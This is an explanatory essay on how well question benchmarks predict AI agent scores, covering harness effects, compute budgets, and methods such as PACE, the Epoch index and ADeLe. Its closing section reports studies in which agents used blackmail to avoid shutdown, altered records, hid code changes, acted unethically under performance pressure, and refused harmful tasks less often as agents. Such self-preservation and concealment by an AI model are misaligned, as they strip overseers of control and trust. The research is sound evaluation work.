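Limits can end an attempt that was going well. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an attempt at one of the 45 hard tasks took about 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, so a limit of 50 messages would have stopped most of them early. Harnesses also cap the length of each response, and they differ in how they respond when a model reaches the cap. When Qwen3.8-27B reached it in Claude Code, the harness prompted the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. This probably explains much of why the model scored 8 to 9 percentage points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Raising the cap seemed to help, but the improvement was small enough to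 be due to chance.

A harness can also make the agent check its work, for example by running a project's tests before accepting a repair. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that explicitly verified their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. That doesn't show how much a compulsory check would help, because an agent may be more likely to reach the checking stage when the task is already going well.

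Finally, harnesses can be faulty. Kapoor and colleagues' agents ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. The researchers also had to discard their results from one harness for tau-bench because its prompt contained examples from the benchmark. Liu and Han cite another study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A low score may therefore result only from a badly connected harness.

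### When the better model depends on the harness

If a good harness raised every model's agent score by the same number of points, the models' ranking would not change, and question scores could still predict it. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. Earlier researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the benchmarks.

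On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness, which controls a browser through software, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. How often a specialised harness beat the researchers' general-purpose one also varied by benchmark: it won 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, but only 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers.

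Statisticians call this an *interaction*. The score *y* of model *m* in harness *h* can be written as

$$y_{mh} = \mu + a_m + b_h + c_{mh}$$

where *μ* is the average score, *a* is what the model adds in an average harness, *b* is what the harness adds for an average model, and *c* is the extra gain or loss from that particular pairing. If every *c* were zero, the better model would be better in every harness.

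*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to see how large *c* can be. Its 100 everyday tasks are modelled on over 10 million real requests to personal assistants. A typical task gives the agent a request of about 43 words and a folder of 188 files, some out of date or contradictory. The agent must meet every requirement to pass. In one task, it has to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that determined the choice. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Most of the others failed because they didn't name the right files.

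The first version of the study, which Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, announced in November, covered 12 models, five harnesses and 53,100 graded runs. The December revision covers 19 models in the same five harnesses and 84,600 attempts. Here are four of its pass rates, for two leading models in the harnesses that their developers make:

| | In Codex (OpenAI) | In Claude Code (Anthropic) |
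|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 64.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 60.0% | 63.0% |

GPT-6 Astra leads by 4.7 points in Codex, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 7.6 points in Claude Code, so the better model for a company depends on which of the two tools it uses. A question-answering score or arena rating gives each model only one number, so whichever model it ranks first, the ranking will be wrong for one of the tools. Repeated attempts at the same tasks usually gave scores within a few points, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. A different set of 100 tasks might still shrink or remove the 4.7-point gap.

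Developers may cause such reversals by training models in their own harnesses. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another. But a model doesn't always score highest in its developer's harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 60.6% in Pi, 56.6% in Claude Code and 56.8% in Codex, its developer's own harness.

Many leaderboards show only one harness for each model. The results page for Terminal-Bench 3.0 lists GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at 33.8%. Because both the model and the harness differ, these scores don't show which model would do better if both used the same harness. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the two leading entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard each solve 396 of the 500 tasks, and that six more are within 14 tasks of them. It tested 29 pairs of entries near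 the top and found no reliable difference within any pair.

### How the shares change among the best models

For a typical model on ShellBench, the best and worst of the five harnesses were 8.3 points apart. In a typical harness, the best and worst of 18 models were 47.9 points apart (the nineteenth model ran in only four harnesses). The model appears to matter far more than the harness, but this is partly because a group of 18 usually has a wider range than a group of five. Among the five best models, the spread between harnesses (9.6 points) was larger than the spread between models (7.9 points).

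The table splits the variance in Koc and colleagues' published scores into the three parts of the formula, which shows directly how much of it comes from the model.

| Source of the variance | 18 models | Five best models |
|---|---|---|
| Model (*a*) | 94% | 19% |
| Harness (*b*) | 0.4% | 40% |
| Particular pairing (*c*), including chance | 5% | 41% |

A model's question-answering score is the same whichever harness the model runs in, so it can explain at most the model's share of the variance in agent scores. Its correlation with those scores therefore can't exceed the square root of that share, which is 0.97 (√0.94) across the 18 models and 0.44 (√0.19) among the five best. Even a perfect measure of a model's average ability would be a poor guide to which pairing of a top model and a harness does best.

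The 19% figure is rough. Four of the five best models had their lowest score in Claude Code, and leaving that harness out raises the model's share to 48% and the limit to 0.69. Technical problems may also explain some of the low scores. Gemini 4 Carbon failed every requirement in about 13% of its attempts in Claude Code and 14% in Pi, but in no more than 1.3% in any other harness. In those attempts it may often have left no finished work, and Koc and colleagues can't tell whether the model, the harness or the equipment caused this.

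When models are close in ability, the harness accounts for more of the differences in their scores. This is the same range restriction that weakens the correlations among similar models. A buyer who knows which harness the company will use can reduce this uncertainty by comparing models in that harness.

Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, but it ranked third, with an average pass rate of 43.0%. All five averages were between 42.2% and 44.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol may have a more important conflict of interest, because it graded 90 of the 100 tasks and was also one of the models tested, finishing third. People rechecked 278 of its grading decisions and agreed with 90% of them.

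### Failed safety checks

Of the 84,600 attempts, 17.1% failed at least one safety check, such as a requirement to keep private details out of a message. Among the attempts that met every correctness requirement, and so would have passed a test of correctness alone, 11.2% failed a safety check.

Safety depended much more on the model than on the harness. The average share of attempts that failed a safety check ranged from 9.4% to 26.1% across models, but only from 16.1% to 18.1% across harnesses. A higher pass rate didn't always mean safer behaviour. Gemini 4 Carbon had the fifth-highest pass rate, but 13.8% of its otherwise correct attempts failed a safety check, compared with 7.9% for GPT-6 Luna, which had the lowest pass rate.

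The 17.1% isn't a rate of harmful actions, because an agent could fail some of these checks by leaving something out. In one task, 646 of 846 attempts failed because the plan did not properly cover a child's pickup from school. The grader may also have been too strict. People rechecked a sample of its results and confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures it had recorded there.

### Do stronger models need less harness?

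Perhaps harnesses mattered in early 2025 because models were weak. If stronger models do well in any harness, question-answering scores should become better predictors of agent scores as models improve.

In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, the blogger micjm (2026) makes part of this argument with data from Ramp, a software company. Ramp ran coding agents in their developers' harnesses and in a generic one that offered only a command line. The post lists the three models whose performance dropped most in the generic harness and the three that dropped least. The table orders them by their overall score on Artificial Analysis's index.

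| Model | Index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

The two strongest models depended little on their own harnesses, which fits the argument. But GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, and one lost 9.8 points in the generic harness while the other lost 0.8. Both of the strongest models in the table are also from Anthropic, so the pattern might reflect how one company trains its models. The harness also changed the order of the models, since GPT-6.1 Terra beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points when each ran in its own harness but lost by 10.6 in the generic one.

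Liu and Han offer better evidence because they also measured how much results vary between identical runs. On the 45 hard tasks, rerunning the same model in the same harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks between pass and fail. Switching to a different harness also changed 13%, while switching to a different model changed 26%. The differences between harnesses in earlier studies that ran each one only once may therefore have been ordinary variation.

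Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested in all three harnesses, solved between 93% and 95% of 391 other tasks in each. Scores that high leave little room for a harness to help, but the model's results also varied little on the 45 hard tasks, where it solved 36 to 38 in each harness. The choice of harness made a large difference to some weaker models, but not always in the same direction. Qwen3.8-27B did worse in OpenCode, as described above, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 percentage points higher on the hard tasks in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

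On ShellBench's everyday tasks, however, stronger models' scores were no more stable across harnesses. The five best models had a typical spread of 9.6 points between harnesses, slightly more than the 8.3 for all 18. Claude Fable 5.2's score varied by 5.3 points, while GPT-6.1 Sol's varied by 11.5. The kind of work may explain the difference. Developers have trained models heavily on programming, where a command line is enough for most jobs, whereas everyday tasks involve email, calendars and scattered documents.

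The argument is therefore fairly convincing for strong models on familiar programming tasks and weak elsewhere. Even where it holds, smaller harness effects wouldn't make model scores useful for choosing among the leading models, because the gaps between those models are shrinking too. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged within 1.1 points of each other on ShellBench, so a harness effect of two points could easily change their order.

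### Budgets

An agent's score also depends on how much computation it gets. One common control is reasoning effort, which sets how much a model thinks before it acts. On ShellBench, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at its lowest setting and 66.4% at its highest. It ranked fifth when every model used its lowest setting and first when every model used its highest. This 15.9-point gain is almost twice the typical spread between harnesses.

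Raising a model's effort setting doesn't always improve its accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Their models date from 2025 or earlier. Of the 19 newer models tested on ShellBench, 18 did better at the highest setting than at the lowest. The exception was Gemini 4 Carbon, whose pass rate fell from 61.3% to 46.0% in the Pi harness but rose from 61.0% to 64.0% in Codex.

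A harness can also spend more by running the whole task several times and submitting the best result. If an agent passes with probability *s* and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts on ShellBench, and at least one of three attempts passed 75.1% of the time. That figure would have been 95% if the attempts were independent, but the model tended to fail the same tasks each time. A harness that made three attempts and always recognised a good one would therefore gain about 13 points at roughly three times the cost. Choosing the wrong attempt would reduce the gain.

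Extra computation can raise a score, so scores are hard to compare without their costs. Kapoor and colleagues looked for models on the *Pareto frontier*, where no other choice gives higher accuracy for the same money. Claude Opus 4.1, the highest-priced model, was on the frontier for only one of the eight benchmarks they ran it on. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with prices more than a hundred times lower, was on it for seven of nine, although a cheap model can be on the frontier without being very accurate. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 to test and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points.

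The harness can change the cost even when it hardly changes the score. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost per attempt was almost the same in all three harnesses. Sending less text at each step doesn't always save money, because a model may take more steps, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did in mini-SWE-agent.

On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had almost the same average pass rate, but each attempt cost an estimated $1.10 with Astra and $0.19 with Sol, or $1.76 and $0.31 per passed task. In the Pi harness, Astra's cost per passed task fell to $0.92 and its pass rate rose to 65.3%, so a company already using Astra could have cut that cost by almost half, and completed slightly more tasks, by changing only the harness.

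## Can a well-chosen set of questions predict agent scores?

If all the models run in the same harness, a carefully chosen set of questions can predict their average agent scores to within a few percentage points. This is the strongest evidence that cheap tests are useful for judging agents. Researchers get these results by combining many benchmarks, or by picking the individual questions that best separate strong agents from weak ones, instead of using the total score of one test such as MMLU.

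### Agent scores from three numbers

The idea goes back to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers usually fit one to a few models from a single family, because developers differ in how much ability they get out of the same computation. Ruan and colleagues proposed that all families share a few underlying abilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into them. If so, a researcher can ignore computation and estimate the abilities from published benchmark scores.

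Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight static benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They ran a principal component analysis, the method Epoch AI later used to find its general capability factor. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third was mostly programming. Epoch's first component explained only about half of the variance, perhaps because Epoch used more varied benchmarks. Their models also ranged from very weak to fairly strong, which raises correlations between benchmarks.

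Each model then has three component scores, *S*₁ to *S*₃, and an S-shaped curve turns them into a predicted agent score:

$$y = \sigma(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha)$$

To test this on agents, the researchers repeated the analysis with chat models and fitted the curve to their scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agent tasks. They left the top tenth of models out of the fit (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard). The curve accurately predicted the scores of the omitted models, even though it was fitted only to models more than ten points weaker. HumanEval, which tests whether models can write short functions, had a large weight in the prediction on both benchmarks.

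These results are promising, but they are only three predictions about two models, both far ahead of the rest. They show that the curve continues upwards, but not whether the method can rank two agents of similar strength. The questions useful for prediction also changed quickly. Among Yu and colleagues' newer models, HumanEval scores had no clear relation to SWE-bench Verified scores. A formula that depends on particular questions therefore needs regular updates.

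### How PACE chooses its questions

PACE, a method Song and colleagues published in 2026, uses individual questions rather than whole benchmarks. They gave 14 models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, about 44,000 questions from 19 non-agent benchmarks. The questions test abilities from logic and planning to reading web pages. They also had the models' scores on four agent benchmarks: GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (where the bug reports include images) and SWT-bench (where the agent writes tests that expose a reported bug).

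For each agent benchmark, the procedure sets one model aside and uses the other 13 as follows:

1. It calculates the rank correlation between the 13 models' results on each question and their agent scores. The size of this correlation, ignoring its sign, is the question's *relevance*.
2. It calculates each question's *leverage*, which measures how much the question contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of results.
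3. It picks some questions by relevance alone and the others by relevance multiplied by leverage, to make up a set of 100.
4. It fits a regression to each of the two groups. Each regression predicts the agent score as a weighted sum of a model's results, and PACE takes a weighted average of the two predictions.
5. It applies the formula to the model that was set aside and compares the prediction with that model's real agent score.

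The procedure then starts again with a different model set aside, until each of the 14 has had its turn.

Leverage comes from a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the table of results as a small number of patterns across models. Every question has a weight *V* in each pattern *c*, and the leverage of question *i* is

$$h_i = \sum_c V_{ci}^2$$

Selecting by relevance alone might yield a hundred questions that all separate the models in the same way. Leverage favours questions that also capture other differences between the models.

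Setting a model aside before choosing the questions is essential because, with only 13 models and 44,000 questions, many questions will track the agent scores by chance. Even if every question were pure noise, roughly a hundred would have a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agent scores, positive or negative. Song and colleagues showed how misleading it can be to test a method on the models used to fit it. They used the lasso, a standard regression method that selects questions and sets their weights in one step. Its average error was 0.5 percentage points on the models it was fitted to and 5.7 points on models set aside. PACE's average errors were 2.9 and 3.8 points, respectively.

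The results for models set aside were:

| Agent benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

The last column comes from a separate regression that uses a version of the formula behind arena ratings to predict which of two models will do better. Random guessing would get 50% of the pairs right.

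At Song and colleagues' prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, running all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs about $595, while the 100 questions cost little more than a dollar. Using 25 questions predicts scores almost as well as using 100, with an average error of 4.0 points and a rank correlation of 0.83.

A developer could also save money by running a random sample of the agent tasks. For a model that solves about 70% of SWE-bench Verified, matching PACE's typical error of 2.1 points would take a sample of around 190 tasks and cost about $230. This agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that PACE is roughly a hundred times cheaper for the same accuracy. But a random sample gives an unbiased estimate for any model, while PACE relies on the new model resembling the 14 old ones.

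### How good is an error of two points?

Whether an error of 2.1 points is small depends on how far apart the models' scores are. The natural comparison is with a baseline that predicts each model's score as the average of the other models' scores, without using the questions.

Song and colleagues don't directly compare PACE with always predicting the average score, but one of their tests comes close. The lasso has a penalty that pushes the weights on questions towards zero. At the heaviest penalty they tried, the weights were almost certainly all zero, so the model could only predict the average. Its error across the four benchmarks was 7.5 points, about twice PACE's 3.8. The questions therefore help predict agent scores.

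The case is weaker for SWE-bench Verified, where the models' scores are so close together that predictions can be nearly useless for ranking the models and still have a small error. The lasso's best result had a rank correlation of only 0.15, yet its error was 2.8 points. PACE reduced the error by 0.7 points. The agent scores come from a leaderboard run by the makers of OpenHands, an open-source harness for coding agents. In *Introducing the OpenHands Index*, OpenHands (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had only a small lead over several rivals on this benchmark.

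No method could rank such similar models perfectly, because a score of 70% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about two points. PACE's rank correlation of 0.67 is also uncertain. With only 14 models, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

The accuracy of the predictions also depends on *bootstrapping*, which Song and colleagues use to account for the noise in agent scores. They repeatedly draw random samples of the agent tasks, recalculate each model's score, and fit the regression to all the resulting scores at once. Without this step, the rank correlation on SWE-bench Verified falls to 0.39, and the average over the four benchmarks falls from 0.81 to 0.66.

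The large effect of bootstrapping on score prediction is surprising, because a least-squares regression trained on many noisy versions of the same score fits their average, which is almost exactly the original score. The extra copies mainly weaken any penalty on large weights, which may explain the gain. If a change this small can raise the correlation from 0.39 to 0.67, the order of the models probably depends on a few near-ties. The results for SWE-bench Multimodal and SWT-bench are more convincing, since their rank correlations were 0.69 and 0.82 even without bootstrapping.

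### Predicting bug fixes from visual puzzles

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified contain only text, but 65 of the 100 questions that PACE chose to predict them test how well a model understands images. These 65 include 34 questions about screenshots of web pages and 29 visual puzzles. Only 7 of the 100 involve writing code. For SWE-bench Multimodal, where images are part of the task, PACE chose just 25 visual questions.

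Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models can answer the programming questions, so those questions barely distinguish them. The visual questions separate the leading models more sharply. But some of the 14, such as Qwen3 Coder, are built only for text, so the visual questions may partly measure whether a developer had the resources to build a model that handles images as well as text.

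A skill that all the models share can't explain differences between them, even if the task requires it. A set of questions can therefore rank today's agents well without testing the skills they use. Similarly, grip strength can help doctors predict a patient's general health, although strengthening the patient's grip won't cure most illnesses.

This matters most when someone acts on the prediction. If a developer improves only its model's ability to interpret images, PACE will predict that the model fixes more bugs, but it won't. Song and colleagues warn that developers could also deliberately train models on the chosen questions. They suggest keeping the questions secret or replacing them regularly.

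The choices look more sensible for the other agent benchmarks. For GAIA, whose tasks come with exact instructions about the form of the answer, PACE picked 37 planning questions and 26 about following instructions. For SWT-bench it picked 56 planning questions, but also 34 about web pages.

### New models and other harnesses

Predicting the scores of one model that was set aside is easier than predicting those of a truly new model, because 11 of the 14 models share a developer with another model in the set. When PACE predicts Claude Opus 4.6, for example, it already has the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both the questions and the agent tasks. A harder test would set aside all of one developer's models, or use older models to predict newer ones.

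Song and colleagues expect larger errors for models designed or trained differently, and recommend repeating the calibration as models change. One use they propose is tracking a model's progress during training. Unfinished models may differ in these ways from the 14 finished ones, so a developer would first need to check some predictions against real agent runs.

All the agent scores also come from one harness, so differences between harnesses can't distort the comparison. But switching harnesses can change which model does better, as it did for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on ShellBench, while the models' answers to PACE's questions stay the same. A company that uses a different harness would have to collect agent scores with that harness and fit the regression again.

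PACE also leaves out one of the five tests in the OpenHands Index, in which the agent builds an application from scratch. According to OpenHands, GPT-5.2 Codex worked twice as long as Claude Opus 4.5 on these tasks and succeeded much more often, although Claude was the better agent overall. It would be useful to know whether single questions can predict this kind of persistence.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

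The Epoch Capabilities Index uses every benchmark score available for a model, rather than a selected set of questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assume that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\bigr)$$

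This formula resembles the one for arena ratings, but it compares a model with a benchmark instead of another model. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope reflects how quickly models go from failing most of a benchmark to passing most of it as capability increases. If the slope is 2, a model whose capability is half a unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%.

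The researchers chose the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible scores existed, but the models that benchmarks share link them together. An early model and a recent one may have no test in common, and any test they did share would probably be impossible for the early one or trivial for the recent one, so the method compares them through the models in between.

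Epoch AI later rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and it excludes arena-style ratings because the formula only works with scores between 0 and 1.

To test the index against agents' work, Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, and then predicted the horizons of the rest. They measured accuracy with

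$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where *y* is the real value, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average. Perfect predictions give 1, always guessing the average gives 0, and anything worse than that gives a negative number.

| Predictor | *R*² for time horizons |
|---|---|
| Capability from all benchmarks | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| FrontierMath | 0.97, with only about ten models in all |
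| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified | below 0 |

The combined measure did better than most single benchmarks, but GPQA Diamond came fairly close. With roughly ten models in the test, the difference between their scores, 0.85 and 0.75, could easily be chance. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, even though it tests agents on programming, as many of METR's own tasks do. The small sample may explain this result better than any weakness in the benchmark.

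The fitted line is

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69C - 4.58}$$

The next table applies it to four models and sets the results beside METR's estimates from January 2026.

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
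| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3.0 hours | 3.6 hours |

Some of these models may have been used to fit the line, so the predictions aren't independent. They do show that the formula gets the overall growth right, from minutes to hours. The largest error is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose actual horizon was 1.6 times the predicted one. An error of this size is enough to put two leading models in the wrong order, since METR's estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of about 1.5.

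As with the forecast from arena ratings, the *R*² is high partly because benchmark scores and time horizons both rose steadily over these years.

### How much of the index comes from agents?

About ten of the index's 38 benchmarks involve agents, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and The Agent Company, so part of its success comes from using some agent scores to predict others. A stricter test would remove these benchmarks and refit the index. GPQA Diamond's result suggests that question-answering benchmarks alone would still predict agent scores well across models of very different strength.

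Predictions from the single number can err in a consistent direction on particular agent benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that the predicted SWE-bench Verified score was too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that developers concentrate on different skills.

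Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The software index is the better choice for a buyer looking for a coding agent because its forecast is more relevant. However, it needs results from software benchmarks, some of which require running the model as an agent, and this reduces the forecast's cost advantage.

Some people already use the index to estimate time horizons before METR has measured them. Anthropic calculates its own version with extra internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistician who has worked with METR and Epoch, uses that version to estimate the time horizons of two Claude models. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly double the time horizon, but that rate may not hold for later models.

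### Matching a model's abilities to a task

Another approach is to rate what each task requires and compare that with what the model can do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in 2026, presents such a method, called ADeLe. It rates tasks on 18 scales, each from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the task is and how much work it contains.

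A language model rates each question on the written scales. A story in which someone looks for a marble in the wrong place because another person secretly moved it might get a 4 for understanding beliefs and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A tested model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, as with METR's 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands on the same scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model probably fails, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. Comparing averages would predict success, because the model's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25. The ratings also suggest why the model fails, whereas PACE's visual puzzles can't show why a repair failed.

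Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and collected 15 models' answers to them. For each model, they trained a program to predict whether the model would get a question right, using the question's ratings and a measure of how easy its answer is to guess. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

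The result was 0.84 for unseen questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unseen tasks and 0.75 for unseen benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the questions' text matched the program on familiar tasks but reached only 0.79 on unseen ones. Predicting from the tested model's average accuracy gives 0.5 in every case, because every question gets the same probability.

In a 2026 essay, the ADeLe Team argue that their scales are also more stable than the Epoch index. A model's position on the index can shift when Epoch adds other models or benchmarks, whereas an ADeLe score depends only on the model's own answers and the fixed scales. They also doubt that one number can describe models that are very good at some tasks and poor at others. Their results support this doubt for individual questions, but the time-horizon results suggest that a single number may be good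 enough for ranking models by average score.

The evidence doesn't yet extend to agents. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their questions require interaction or adapting to new information. The newest models in the study were from the generation of OpenAI's o1, and accuracy on unseen benchmarks fell most for models that reason before answering, as most agents now do.

Rating an agent task is also harder than rating a question. The text of a bug report doesn't show how many files the agent will have to search, or whether an error message will reveal its first mistake. The rating would have to cover the codebase and the tools too, and might have to change with the harness.

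### An average score and a single task

PACE and the Epoch index predict how many tasks an agent will complete, while ADeLe tries to predict which ones. The average is much easier to predict because luck on individual tasks largely cancels out. If an agent has a 70% chance on each of 500 independent tasks, its score will usually be within about two points of 70%, since

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.02$$

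A forecaster can therefore get the total almost exactly right without knowing anything about which 350 tasks the agent will solve.

A company choosing one model for thousands of similar jobs mainly needs to know the model's average success rate. That average can be very different from the model's chance of success on a particular job, which matters more to someone deciding whether to hand over that job. GPT-5 succeeded about 50% of the time on METR's tasks near its time horizon, but it always solved many of those tasks and always failed many others. If a company could tell the two groups apart in advance, it could give the first to the agent and the second to its staff.

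Even a perfect rating of the task and the model would leave some outcomes uncertain. Liu and Han's repeated runs showed that the same model in the same harness can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. For tasks like these, the best possible forecast is a probability, and a company can check that probability only by running the agent on the same task several times.

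## Do answers to safety questions predict what an agent does?

PACE and the Epoch index forecast how many tasks an agent can complete. It is harder to forecast from questions what an agent tends to do, because a model that correctly says how to act in a situation may act differently when it has tools and a task to finish. Models often refuse a harmful request in chat but carry out a similar one as agents. Their answers give some information about their actions, but there is little evidence that ranking models by their answers correctly ranks them by safety.

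Researchers ask safety questions in two main ways. They send harmful requests in a chat and count how many the model refuses, or they describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. One item in TrustLLM, a widely cited set of tests, tells the model that it is babysitting and offers a choice between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Any model that understands the question can work out which answer the questioner wants. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) quotes this item and argues that such questionnaires can't establish whether an agent is safe.

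### Why an answer and an action can differ

An agent sees a very different prompt from a model that answers a questionnaire. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young imagine an AI company that will soon replace its model with a version that has more safety training. In a questionnaire, the model would read a short description of the situation, including the fact that it could secretly copy itself, and say whether it would. An agent in the same position would receive chat messages about lunch, an email about the new version, a fire-safety policy and a folder of deployment files, but no moral question. It would have to work out that the email concerned its own replacement, and think of copying itself, before its stated values could affect what it did.

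The examples used in standard safety training also differ from agent tasks. Most compare two written answers to a short prompt, so a model may learn to write refusals without learning to avoid harmful tool calls. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to misbehave. Standard safety training made it behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Developers can train on agent tasks instead, but this costs more, and the good behaviour may not carry over to another harness.

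An agent also has a goal that can conflict with a rule, so it may have to break the rule to finish its task. A questionnaire gives a model no such reason to break one. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes a benchmark called ODCV-Bench that puts agents under pressure to meet performance targets. In up to 93.5% of cases, models recognised that their actions had been unethical, so they would probably do well on a questionnaire about ethics.

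In an older set of simulations, agents from all the leading developers sometimes used blackmail to avoid being shut down, at rates of up to 96% of runs. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests, but its later case studies describe other misconduct, including agents that altered records or hid a change to some code. Better results on a known scenario therefore don't guarantee good conduct in a new one.

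Some harm becomes visible only over several steps. Reading a customer list, copying it to a shared folder and making a folder public are all ordinary office tasks, and a model could reasonably agree to any one of them. Together they expose the customers' data. When an agent refuses also matters, because it may already have made several tool calls.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question remains open. The most direct way to settle it is to give models the same request both as a question and as an agent task.

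### The same requests in chat and with tools

Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *AgentHarm*. They wrote 110 malicious agent tasks, in areas such as fraud and harassment, that each required two to eight simulated tools. They also tested four models on similar requests that needed only a written answer.

| Model | Refused in chat | Refused as an agent |
|---|---|---|
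| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.2% | 86.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 88.6% |

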